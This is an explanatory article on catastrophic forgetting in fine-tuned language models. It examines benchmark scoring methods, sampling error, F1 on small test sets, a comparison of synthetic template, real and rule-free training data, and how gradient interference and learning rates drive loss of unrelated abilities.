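# Does fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task make it worse at unrelated tasks?

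## What fine-tuning is and how harm to other tasks is measured

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller dataset. Developers routinely fine-tune general models, usually to make them better at one job, such as answering chemistry questions or judging whether two shop listings describe the same product. After fine-tuning on one narrow task, a model often scores differently, and in many cases worse, on tasks that were not part of that training. Researchers call a drop in these scores forgetting.

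In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. A single round of training on the new sums ruined its answers to the old ones, an effect they named catastrophic interference. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) treats the loss of abilities in fine-tuned language models as the same problem on a larger scale.

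### From next-token prediction to a fine-tuned model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in most current models. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Predicting that much text well requires grammar, facts, some arithmetic and the conventions of many kinds of document, all stored in one shared set of weights.

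Supervised fine-tuning keeps this procedure and swaps the text for pairs of a prompt and a wanted answer. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is for one pair

loss = −[log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …]

with one term for each token of the wanted answer. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The training program then works out the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and takes a step: each weight moves against its gradient by an amount that the learning rate scales. (Common optimisers also rescale the gradient, but the learning rate still sets the size of the step.)

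A batch is the group of examples used in one step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a model on 2,674 chemistry examples for two epochs. That takes about 334 steps with batches of 16, or about 84 with batches of 64. They tried learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001, a twentyfold range.

The loss has no term for any other task, so a training step that makes the chemistry answers more likely lowers the loss even if it makes the model worse at algebra.

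Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each large weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. Training changes only B and A. The largest GPT-3 model uses vectors of 12,288 numbers, so a full update to one square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 4, B and A have 98,304 entries in total. B starts at zero, so until the first training step the model behaves exactly like its base model, the model before fine-tuning.

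Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities, because LoRA adds the learned update BA for every input, including inputs unrelated to the new task. Abro and Tahir note for this reason that forgetting can persist under LoRA.

### Gain and retention

Two differences describe the outcome of a fine-tuning run. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues they are

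ΔL = (score on the new task after fine-tuning) − (score on the new task before)

ΔR = (average score on unrelated tasks after fine-tuning) − (average score on unrelated tasks before)

ΔL is the gain on the fine-tuned task. ΔR is the change in retention, and a negative value means forgetting. In one run, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights, on the chemistry questions. Its chemistry score rose from 33.9% to 68.6%, a ΔL of +34.6 points. Its average over nine unrelated categories fell from 61.9% to 60.5%, a ΔR of −1.4 points.

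That looks like a very good trade-off, but the average combines very different changes. In the same run, the score for following instructions fell by 9 points, from 73.3% to 64.2%, while the score for writing code rose by almost 6. Abro and Tahir object to averages for this reason and record the change on each benchmark separately. Of the 14 fine-tuned models they examined, 13 had collapsed on at least one benchmark. An average is still useful for comparing many runs, but it can't rule out a large drop on one benchmark. It also depends on which benchmarks are included, and with equal weights a test of 541 prompts counts as much as one of 14,042 questions.

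### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and there are two main ways of marking it.

The evaluator can have the model choose among given options without writing anything. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation. For each option, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens after the question, and the option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so some evaluators divide the total by the option's length. The prompt may contain only the question, with each answer's text scored as a continuation, or it may also include a lettered list of options, in which case only the letters are scored.

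Alternatively, the model writes its answer freely and a program checks it by matching it against the right answer, running the code, or counting the paragraphs. This is closer to real use, but the answers are harder to mark. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing are the models being tested. This difficulty is a large part of why so many benchmarks are multiple choice.

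The two methods can give very different scores for the same model. *Cookbook* (Narayan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores for the unmodified open model Mistral-7B on PIQA, a benchmark of two-option questions. It got 82.1% with a standard program that compares the options' probabilities, but 44.3% in the paper's other tests, which is worse than random guessing. A smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, scored 0.0% in tests of the second kind, a result that comparing option probabilities would be very unlikely to produce on two-option questions. The low scores make sense if the models had to write out their choice and often wrote something that matched neither option.

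A model can't fail by answering in the wrong format when the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answer options, but when it writes its own answer, forgetting the expected format lowers its score as much as forgetting the fact. Joshi and colleagues found most of the loss in written answers, so the choice of method partly determines how much forgetting a study reports. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators mostly use option probabilities for models fresh from pretraining and exact matching for models with later training. A before-and-after comparison has to use the same method for both.

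The test also has to use the same question format before and after fine-tuning, because changing the format can shift a score more than most fine-tuning runs do. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on the same school science questions, once with the answers scored as continuations and once with a lettered list. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with continuations and 72.4% with the list, while Falcon-7B, a model of similar size, fell from 40.2% to 25.9%.

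Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in this field:

- MMLU has 14,042 four-option questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, with two suggested ways of doing something, one of them sensible.
- BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, each with a passage that settles the answer.
- HellaSwag has 10,042 short descriptions, each with four possible continuations.
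- TyDiQA pairs a question with a document, and the answer is normally a short stretch of the document.
- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write exactly four paragraphs", an example from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

IFEval results from different papers may not be comparable, because the benchmark has four scores. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval, defines them by whether the unit is a prompt or a single instruction and whether the check is strict or loose. A reply that follows two of a prompt's three instructions scores 0 at the prompt level and two thirds at the instruction level.

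### How far a score moves by chance

Suppose that a model answers 45% of 1,000 questions correctly. Those questions are a sample from all the questions that the benchmark's makers might have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong, where p is the share correct and n the number of questions:

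SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.45 × 0.55/1000) ≈ 0.016

That is 1.6 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, here from about 42% to 48%.

Forgetting is measured as the difference between two scores, each of which has sampling error. If two scores of this kind are independent, the standard error of their difference is 2.2 points, and a drop has to exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But the base model and the fine-tuned model normally answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.6 points and the threshold to about 3. The correlation between a model and its fine-tuned version is probably higher than that. This calculation requires the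 result on every question, though, and papers often report only the totals.

Narayan and colleagues report baseline scores for the same unmodified Mistral-7B in two experiments. It scored 44.3% and 46.4% on PIQA, and 15.0% and 17.8% on TyDiQA. If each figure rests on 1,000 sampled questions, as in the paper's single-task tests, chance alone could easily produce gaps of this size. A two-point loss on such a test is therefore weak evidence of harm.

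Larger benchmarks make it easier to detect small differences, but even MMLU's 14,042 questions are too few to separate some closely ranked models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, the largest of these being 1.3 points. The analysis corrected for the number of comparisons, and studies of forgetting need to do the same. A researcher who tests nine unrelated benchmarks for harm, each at the usual 5% level, has about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

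The simple formula also omits some sources of error. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Fine-tuning is also partly random, so repeating a run with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model. Joshi and colleagues ran each set-up three times, and the gains in their main comparison typically varied by one to three points. Abro and Tahir measured a drift of about one point in their scores and, as a rule of thumb, count a benchmark as damaged only when its score falls by three points or more.

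### F1 scores

For some tasks accuracy is a poor measure. Take product matching, where the model sees two listings and answers "yes" if they describe the same item. If only a quarter of the pairs match, a model that always answers "no" is 75% accurate and useless. F1 avoids this by ignoring the correct "no" answers:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In calculating F1, a hit is a matching pair that the model recognises, so a model that always answers "no" scores zero. A model that always answers "yes" can score surprisingly well, so a base model's respectable F1 may not reflect any ability to match pairs. Narayan and colleagues used two matching sets, one of beers with 91 test pairs and one of songs on iTunes and Amazon with 109. GPT-Neo-1.3B scored 26.7 on the beers and 39.7 on the songs before any fine-tuning. A model that always answers "yes" would get the same scores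 if 14 of the beer pairs and 27 of the song pairs match.

On test sets this small and unbalanced, F1 is unstable because it depends mostly on the few pairs that match. With 27 matches among 109 pairs, a model with 20 hits, 10 false alarms and 7 misses has an F1 of 70. With two fewer hits and two more false alarms, its F1 drops to 63, although only four answers have changed and accuracy has fallen by less than 4 points. The standard error of F1 in this example is around 7 points, more than four times that of the 1,000-question accuracy above and about twice what the accuracy formula would give. A model that only becomes more likely to answer "no" can lose most of its F1 without getting worse at telling two songs apart.

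### The question and the three kinds of training data

When does fine-tuning on a narrow task lower scores on unrelated tasks by more than noise, by how much, and why? A drop can have at least three causes, and studies often don't distinguish between them. Interference occurs when a weight change that helps the new task alters the answers to another task that relies on the same weights. Overfitting occurs when the model fits its training examples, or their style of answer, too closely. The model may also learn a good rule but apply it to inputs where the rule is wrong.

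Real task data makes these hard to separate, since it brings natural wording, a rule and an answer format all at once. Researchers can take the ingredients apart by varying the data, and the song-matching task shows how:

- Natural-language task data consists of real examples with real answers, here pairs of listings from iTunes and Amazon, each with a label for whether they match.
- Rule-bearing synthetic data comes from a program. It fills the first listing with random tokens, makes the second either a lightly altered copy or a fresh random string, and sets the answer to "yes" if the two overlap enough. The text is gibberish, but the answer follows from it.
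- Rule-free data keeps the instruction and the layout and puts random tokens in place of both the listings and the answer, so that there is nothing to work out.

Narayan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on data of each kind and tested it on the same three tasks every time.

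## Three kinds of training data compared directly

Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University ran this comparison in October 2024 as a side check in a paper on Cookbook, a method for producing fine-tuning data with short programs. Such data usually comes from people, who are slow and expensive, or from other language models, whose owners' terms of service may forbid it. A program that strings random tokens together avoids both problems, but it is only useful if a model can learn something from the result.

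### How a template makes an example

A template is a Python function for one task. It draws a random sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary and derives the other inputs from that sequence with a few list operations, such as copying a span, replacing some tokens or shuffling. It then computes the correct answer from the inputs and puts everything into the wording of the real task.

For two-option questions like those in PIQA, the template generates a random "sentence" and two random options, then adds some of the sentence's tokens to one option, which becomes the right answer. For questions about a document, as in TyDiQA, the "document" is a run of random tokens, the "question" is a span copied from it, and the answer is that span together with the three tokens on either side. In both templates, the answer depends only on which tokens the inputs share. The functions are simple enough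 that GPT-4, after seeing two worked examples, wrote a template that did the same thing as the handwritten one.

The matching template, which the comparison depends on, works like this:

1. The program draws a random sequence of tokens and prints it as Product A.
2. It tosses a coin. On heads it replaces every token, so that Product B is unrelated gibberish of the same length. On tails it replaces each token with a small probability, the noise setting, so that Product B is a copy or near-copy of Product A.
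3. It counts the tokens that the two sequences share. If the count is greater than (1 − noise) × (length of Product A), the answer is "yes", and otherwise "no".
4. It prints an instruction above the products and the question "Are Product A and Product B the same?" below them, followed by the answer.

Narayan and colleagues print a sample item in which both products are "occur Competing TObuiltembean Hollywood met" and the answer is "yes". If the program had replaced "Hollywood" in Product B with another token, the answer would still be "yes" under a loose noise setting but "no" under a strict one.

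Step 3 can make "yes" answers much rarer than "no" answers. If the noise setting is 0.2 and the sequences have ten tokens, a "yes" needs at least nine shared tokens, and only about 38% of the near-copies have that many. The rest get a "no", and only about one answer in five across the whole dataset is "yes". Narayan and colleagues don't report the noise setting, so the real share could be quite different. The share matters because a model's F1 depends heavily on how readily it answers "yes".

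The template's rule is close to what works on real matching data. *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms* (Papadakis, Christen and Kirielle, 2023) examined 13 established datasets, and one of its measures of difficulty is almost the same rule. For each pair of records, it divided the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two records together, tried every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99, and kept the best F1. From this and three other kinds of test, the paper concluded that most of the 13 datasets are rather easy. The 13 established datasets in *Datasets for Supervised Matching in Clean-Clean Entity Resolution* (2022) include iTunes-Amazon, in a structured and a "dirty" version. A model that learns to count shared tokens has therefore probably learned a good part of real product matching, which makes an improvement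 on song listings after training on gibberish less surprising.

### Template data against real song listings

Narayan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on the matching template and another on real pairs from iTunes-Amazon. They then tested both and the unmodified model on three tasks. The iTunes-Amazon scores below are F1 and the others are accuracy, all from 0 to 100.

| Test | Unmodified Mistral-7B | After template data | After real song pairs |
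| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iTunes-Amazon | 69.6 | 82.3 | 87.5 |
| PIQA | 44.3 | 46.0 | 41.2 |
| TyDiQA | 15.0 | 20.0 | 7.7 |

Training on real song pairs produced the larger gain on song matching but lowered scores on both unrelated tasks, by 3.1 points on PIQA and by 7.3 on TyDiQA, about half the model's earlier TyDiQA score. Training on template data raised all three scores. Narayan and colleagues conclude that a model overfits less when it learns a rule over random tokens than when it learns the task from language, and suggest this may be why their synthetic datasets compete well with ordinary ones.

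On song matching itself, the five-point advantage of the model fine-tuned on real data amounts to only three answers. The test set has 109 pairs, of which 27 match (*Entity Matching by Pool-based Active Learning*, 2022). That model's F1 of 87.5 can only come from 21 hits, 6 misses and no false alarms. The other fine-tuned model's F1 of 82.3 (82.35 with the last digit cut off) can only come from the same hits and misses plus 3 false alarms.

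Learning what form the answer should take may also explain much of both gains over the unmodified model. Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?*, tested GPT-3, a far larger model, on the same question without any fine-tuning. On iTunes-Amazon, GPT-3 scored 65.9 when the prompt contained only the question, 86.6 when it also contained ten randomly chosen solved pairs, and 98.2 when those ten pairs were hand-picked. Ten examples can't teach a model much about music, so most of the improvement probably came from showing it which differences between two listings matter and what an answer should look like. The researchers also counted any reply other than "yes" or "no" as a "no", so a matching pair counted as missed whenever the model wrote something else.

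Template data also helped models other than Mistral-7B. GPT-Neo and Cerebras-GPT, each with 1.3 billion weights, started at 39.7 and 40.0 on iTunes-Amazon, about what a model gets by answering "yes" every time. After training on the matching template, they scored 69.6 and 55.4. But Narayan and colleagues used only Mistral-7B to compare how template data and real task data affect performance on unrelated tasks.

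### The same layout without a rule

Unlike the real song pairs, the template data has no language in it, but it keeps the instruction, the layout and the final "yes" or "no". To test whether the rule mattered or only the layout, Narayan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on rule-free data, in which the answers are also random tokens, and ran the same three tests.

| Test | Unmodified Mistral-7B | After rule-free data |
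| --- | --- | --- |
| iTunes-Amazon | 69.7 | 19.5 |
| PIQA | 46.4 | 44.2 |
| TyDiQA | 17.8 | 15.1 |

The main text reports this result as an average drop of 18.3 accuracy points. Song matching fell by 50.2 points, which is 91% of the total, while the other two scores fell by 2.2 and 2.7. The song matching drop is also measured in F1, so the average mixes two metrics. A reader who sees only the average would think that rule-free data does heavy damage across the board, but only the song matching score fell sharply.

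The drop in song matching is real, even with only 109 test pairs. A model that always answered "yes" would score 39.7, and one that tossed a coin for each pair would score about 33. The fine-tuned model scored 19.5, which is worse than either and means it found at most 11 of the 27 matches.

It is much less clear that the drop counts as forgetting an unrelated task, because Narayan and colleagues don't say which templates they stripped of their rules. Perhaps they stripped only the matching template. Song matching would then be the only test whose wording the training data copied, so its collapse would be damage to the fine-tuned task itself, and scores on the unrelated tasks, PIQA and TyDiQA, hardly changed. Or they may have trained a separate model for each test on that test's own stripped template, as they did with the normal templates in most of their single-task experiments. In that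 case the table contains no unrelated task. Either way, the table shows no large loss outside the task that the training data imitated.

### Which of the changes exceed chance

Neither table includes error bars or the number of test questions. For their other single-task tests, Narayan and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each benchmark, or used the whole test set if it was smaller. If they did the same here, Miller's formula gives the standard error of each change on PIQA and TyDiQA. The figures below treat the scores before and after fine-tuning as independent.

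| Test and training data | Change in points | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIQA, template | +1.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| PIQA, real song pairs | −3.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| PIQA, rule-free | −2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| TyDiQA, template | +5.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| TyDiQA, real song pairs | −7.3 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| TyDiQA, rule-free | −2.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

For a single comparison, a ratio above about 2 makes chance an unlikely explanation. With six comparisons, the threshold should be about 2.6. All three PIQA changes fall below it, as does the TyDiQA loss after rule-free data. The TyDiQA loss after real song pairs is far above it, and the TyDiQA gain after template data is also above it, but not by a wide margin.

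If the models answered the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the 3.1-point loss on PIQA is twice its standard error, which is borderline for a single comparison and not enough when making six. Narayan and colleagues also drew three test samples for their other single-task experiments, and averaging over three samples here would shrink the standard errors further.

After rule-free training, the model scored 44.2 on PIQA and 15.1 on TyDiQA, almost exactly what the unmodified model scored in the other experiment (44.3 and 15.0). The drops on these two tasks are about as large as the differences between the unmodified model's scores in the two experiments, so they are not evidence of harm.

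For PIQA there is also a second measurement. Narayan and colleagues ran the standard option-probability program on a Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned on the matching template. Its PIQA score was 82.10%, against 82.05% for the unmodified model. That agrees with reading the 1.7-point gain as noise. (The same program found a loss of almost 19 points on BoolQ, so their conclusion that the matching template "doesn't hurt base performance on other tasks" holds only for the two tasks in their table.)

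Sampling error doesn't include variation between training runs. Narayan and colleagues used three random seeds to select test questions, but don't report repeating any fine-tuning run. If their results varied between runs about as much as those of Joshi and colleagues, we could still trust the 7.3-point loss on TyDiQA, but the 5.0-point gain would be in some doubt.

Training on real song pairs cut the model's TyDiQA score by about half, and this is the only one of the six changes on tests other than song matching that has strong evidence. The evidence that template data improved the TyDiQA score is moderately good. The PIQA results don't show a reliable difference between training on any of the three kinds of data and no training.

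### What else differed between the runs

On TyDiQA, the two kinds of data moved the score in opposite directions. Narayan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between random tokens and natural language. But their two training runs also differed in several other ways, any of which could explain some or all of the gap.

The most important difference is the amount of data. The iTunes-Amazon training set has 156 pairs, whereas the template generates a new batch at every step, so it practically never repeats an example. The settings tried for the template models ranged from 100 to 500 steps with batches of 8 to 64, or between 800 and 32,000 examples. If training on the song pairs lasted about as long, the model saw each pair at least 5 times and possibly as many as 205 times. A model that sees a pair that often can lower its loss by memorising it, and the weight changes that do this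 are no use on any other input. When every step uses new random tokens, the model can keep lowering its loss only by learning the rule.

Two control runs would have separated the effect of repetition from the effect of the language. One would train on a fixed set of 156 template examples, repeated as often as the song pairs. The other would train on a larger natural dataset, such as Amazon-Google, a set of software listings whose usual training split has 6,874 pairs according to *Entity Matching by Pool-based Active Learning*. Narayan and colleagues report neither run. They did train on template data for 1,000 steps, two to ten times longer than usual, and found slightly lower scores on three tasks and steady gains on two, including TyDiQA, so some scores can still fall during long training on fresh data.

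The share of "yes" answers may have differed too. The usual iTunes-Amazon training split has 321 pairs, 78 of them matches. The natural data had 156 pairs, exactly twice 78, which suggests that Narayan and colleagues kept all the matches and an equal number of non-matches, though the paper doesn't confirm this. If so, half the answers in the natural data were "yes", compared with about a quarter in the test set and an unknown share in the template data.

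The comparison is also weak because it uses a single dataset to represent natural language as a whole. Song matching has one-word answers ("yes" or "no"), a small test set and a specialised vocabulary of titles, artists and prices. TyDiQA answers are very different, since they are stretches of text copied from a document. Fine-tuning on natural-language tasks with longer answers might well lower TyDiQA scores less, and fine-tuning on another yes/no task might lower them just as much. One dataset is not enough to tell which of its features lowered the scores.

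Unreported training settings are another problem. Narayan and colleagues searched 80 combinations of four learning rates (0.000004 to 0.00008), four batch sizes and five training lengths, but they describe this search only for the template models. They don't say which combination they chose or what score they used to choose it, and they give no settings for the run on song pairs. A model trained at the lowest of these learning rates stays much closer to its starting point than one trained at the highest, and this alone could determine which of two models forgets more. Choosing settings by performance on the fine-tuned task would also ignore retention, and might lead to settings that change the model little for one kind of data and a lot for the other.

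They also don't say whether they changed all the weights or used LoRA, and the difference can be very large. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) reports results for Llama3-8B, a later open model from Meta, after fine-tuning on maths problems. Full fine-tuning cut its MMLU score from 65.9% to 44.1%, while LoRA left it at 65.8%. The two methods gave nearly the same result in maths, 81.8% and 80.9%. Since the choice of method can change the MMLU score by more than 20 points, a 12-point gap between two runs with unreported settings is hard to attribute to the data.

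The conclusion of Narayan and colleagues could still be right despite these objections. The direction of the result fits a simple explanation, that training on data with a clear rule and no repeated examples has little effect on the rest of the model. But the experiment was a short check in an appendix, and it changed the language, the number of examples, and possibly the answer balance and the settings all at once.

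### The nearest independent comparison

A few months earlier, Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment on an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, aiming to improve how models find information in long texts. In their synthetic task, the model gets 85 small dictionaries that map integers to integers and has to report the value of one key and which dictionary contains it. Like the matching template, the task has a fixed rule and no meaningful text apart from the instructions.

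They fine-tuned the model on 350 such examples for two epochs. They also fine-tuned other copies on three published datasets for long texts, using roughly the same number of training tokens in every case: MultidocQA (questions about several documents), IN2 (questions whose answers lie in one or more parts of a long text) and Needle-in-a-haystack (finding a fact planted in a long text). The table shows the change in points on five general benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general knowledge questions.

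| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic dictionaries | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| MultidocQA | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| IN2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −6.3 | −6.7 |

Training on the synthetic data left all five scores unchanged. Every dataset containing ordinary text lowered both knowledge scores, and Needle-in-a-haystack cut the NQ-Open score from 11.6% to 4.9%. The pattern was the same on TyDiQA, but this comparison is better designed because the amounts of training text were similar and the synthetic score is an average over three training runs, each with new data and a new seed. The synthetic set was small and fixed, and the model saw each example twice, so synthetic training can be harmless without a constant supply of new data.

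The losses, however, are concentrated in the two tests of factual recall. None of the natural datasets lowered scores on MMLU or HellaSwag by as much as one point, the largest loss on GSM8K was 1.4 points, and IN2 didn't lower scores on three of the five benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the factual content of the training text causes the losses, since models trained on facts they didn't know before become more likely to make things up. This differs from Narayan and colleagues' explanation because it attributes the losses to new facts rather than to natural wording or overfitting to a task. It could also apply to song listings, which are full of names and titles, but it would not easily explain a loss on TyDiQA, where the answer is normally in the document.

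Xiong and colleagues also used light training. The learning rate was 0.000005, close to the lowest in the Cookbook search, and two epochs on 350 examples in batches of 16 take only about 44 steps. The flat scores may be due as much to these settings as to the data. The study had no rule-free data, so it covers two of the three kinds.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full three-way comparison on a model newer than Mistral-7B, which dates from 2023. Work on later models uses only natural-language data. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024) includes Llama-3.1-8B and real matching data, but its test sets are all matching tasks (shop products, software, bibliographic entries), so they can't show whether performance fell on unrelated tasks. The maths experiment with Llama3-8B measures unrelated tasks, but doesn't compare the maths problems with synthetic data.

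## Interference: how an update for one task changes the answers to others

After training on song listings, Mistral-7B lost about half of its score on TyDiQA, an unrelated benchmark. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every task. The arithmetic of a single training step shows when an update for one task harms another.

### One training step and its effect on another task

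Let η be the learning rate, g_new the gradient of the fine-tuned task's loss, and g_old the gradient of some other task's loss at the same weights. In the simplest form of training, one step changes the weights by Δ = −η g_new. If the step is small, a Taylor expansion gives the change in the other task's loss:

change in L_old ≈ g_old · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

= −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

The first-order part, −η (g_old · g_new), is the agreement term. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_new = (1, 2) and g_old = (1, −1). The gradients have the same sign for the first weight and opposite signs for the second, and their dot product is 1 − 2 = −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, this term raises the other task's loss by 0.1. If g_old were (2, −1), the dot product would be zero, and the step would not change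 the other task's loss to first order.

The second-order part, ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new), is the curvature term. H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the other task's loss along each weight changes as each weight moves. Near a minimum of that loss, the curvature term is zero or positive whatever direction the update takes, so it never lowers the loss. Halving the learning rate η cuts this term to a quarter but only halves the agreement term.

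Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derived the agreement term in this way and tested it on Qwen and Llama models with one to seven billion weights. They trained each model on the questions it got wrong in four benchmarks, then counted how many of its previously correct answers became wrong. Among the correctly answered questions whose gradients opposed the training gradient, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. After training, Qwen2.5-7B got 36.0% of the strongly opposed MMLU questions wrong, compared with 0.9% of the weakly opposed ones. The gap was wide in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, where it got 12.6% of the strongly opposed questions and 11.1% of the weakly opposed ones wrong.

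This comparison alone doesn't show that direction matters. A question that a model only just gets right has a high loss, so it tends to have a large gradient, and almost any change to the weights can make the model get it wrong. But Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the MMLU questions it had got wrong. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned 127 of them but forgot 193 that it had got right. When they updated only the weights on which the two gradients had the same sign, it learned 189 and forgot none. This is good evidence that opposed gradients cause forgetting, though the method used the gradients of the same questions on which they then measured forgetting. Those questions also came from the same benchmark as the training questions, so they are hardly an unrelated task.

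The agreement term may matter much less for a model's general ability with language. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) drop it and keep only the curvature term. They reason that pretraining ends near a minimum of the pretraining loss, where the gradient is close to zero. The two positions are compatible, because a gradient that averages to zero over a huge body of text can still be far from zero on a particular set of exam questions.

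### Noise, steady movement and the learning rate

The curvature term partly explains why the learning rate matters. This simplified example has only one weight, w, unlike a real network. The other task's loss is ½ × 8 × w², so its curvature is 8, and the base model starts at the minimum, w = 0. Every gradient of the new task has size 1, so each step moves w by the learning rate.

Suppose the gradients are pure noise, so each step goes left or right at random. After n steps, the average w² is n × η². Ten steps at a rate of 0.1 give an average w² of 0.1 and a loss of about 0.4. A hundred steps at 0.01 cover the same total distance but give an average w² of 0.01 and a loss of 0.04. If instead every step goes in the same direction, w ends at 1 in both cases.

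| Steps | Learning rate | Total distance | Cost if directions are random | Cost if direction is constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 | 4 |

In real training, gradients from different batches share a common direction, which teaches the task, and differ by a random part that depends on the examples in each batch. In the sketch, a lower learning rate removes most of the harm to other tasks from the random part, but none of the harm from the common direction. The sketch ignores the interactions among billions of weights and the rescaling that common optimisers do, and it assumes that the gradients stay the same size throughout training.

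In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 million weights on English until all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to that same loss at various learning rates. The models forgot less English at lower rates, but with diminishing returns. Below some rate, further cuts increased the number of steps proportionally without reducing forgetting.

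### Feature drift and sharpness

A fair test of the learning rate has to compare models that have learned the new task equally well, since a model that has barely trained will have forgotten little. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) made this comparison in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, using four open models of about one billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each model at several constant learning rates on assistant conversations published by Anthropic, and tracked its average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including PIQA and HellaSwag. Every run lowered that average. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates lost more accuracy.

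Part of the drop from the base model may come from the test, because the fine-tuned models were given the questions in a chat format and the base models weren't. The format can't explain the differences between learning rates, since it was the same for all the fine-tuned models. The training conversations are also broader than a narrow task. Equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on new conversations, and Rofin and colleagues deliberately left that performance out of the comparison.

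They then looked inside the models. As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors carry what the model has worked out so far. To see how far fine-tuning had changed them, Rofin and colleagues

1. ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and collected the vectors at one layer,
2. found, for each model, the k directions along which its vectors vary most, which together span a k-dimensional subspace, and
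3. computed the angles between the two subspaces and averaged them.

In symbols, with the k directions of each model as the rows of Q_base and Q_FT, and σᵢ as the i-th singular value of their product,

mean principal angle = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ)

With k = 1, this is the angle between two lines. It is zero for identical models and grows as the fine-tuned model relies more on different directions, which Rofin and colleagues call feature drift. The angle does not detect changes within a subspace if the subspace itself stays the same. On Gemma 3, however, it correlated almost perfectly with a second measure based on sparse autoencoders, which break the vectors into more interpretable parts.

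At the same training loss, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had drifted further, and most of this difference arose early in training. To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured the loss and the angle at points along each of the first 100 steps. The angle grew in proportion to the length of the step, but the loss fell by less and less, because a long step continues past the point where the loss falls fastest.

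If the new task's own loss in the one-weight sketch also has curvature 8, a step at learning rate η lowers that loss by a fraction 1 − 4η of what the slope alone would give. This fraction is 96% at a rate of 0.01 and 60% at 0.1, so the weights have to move 1.6 times as far at the higher rate to make the same progress. At 0.25 the step makes no progress, because it ends at a point with the same loss on the other side of the minimum.
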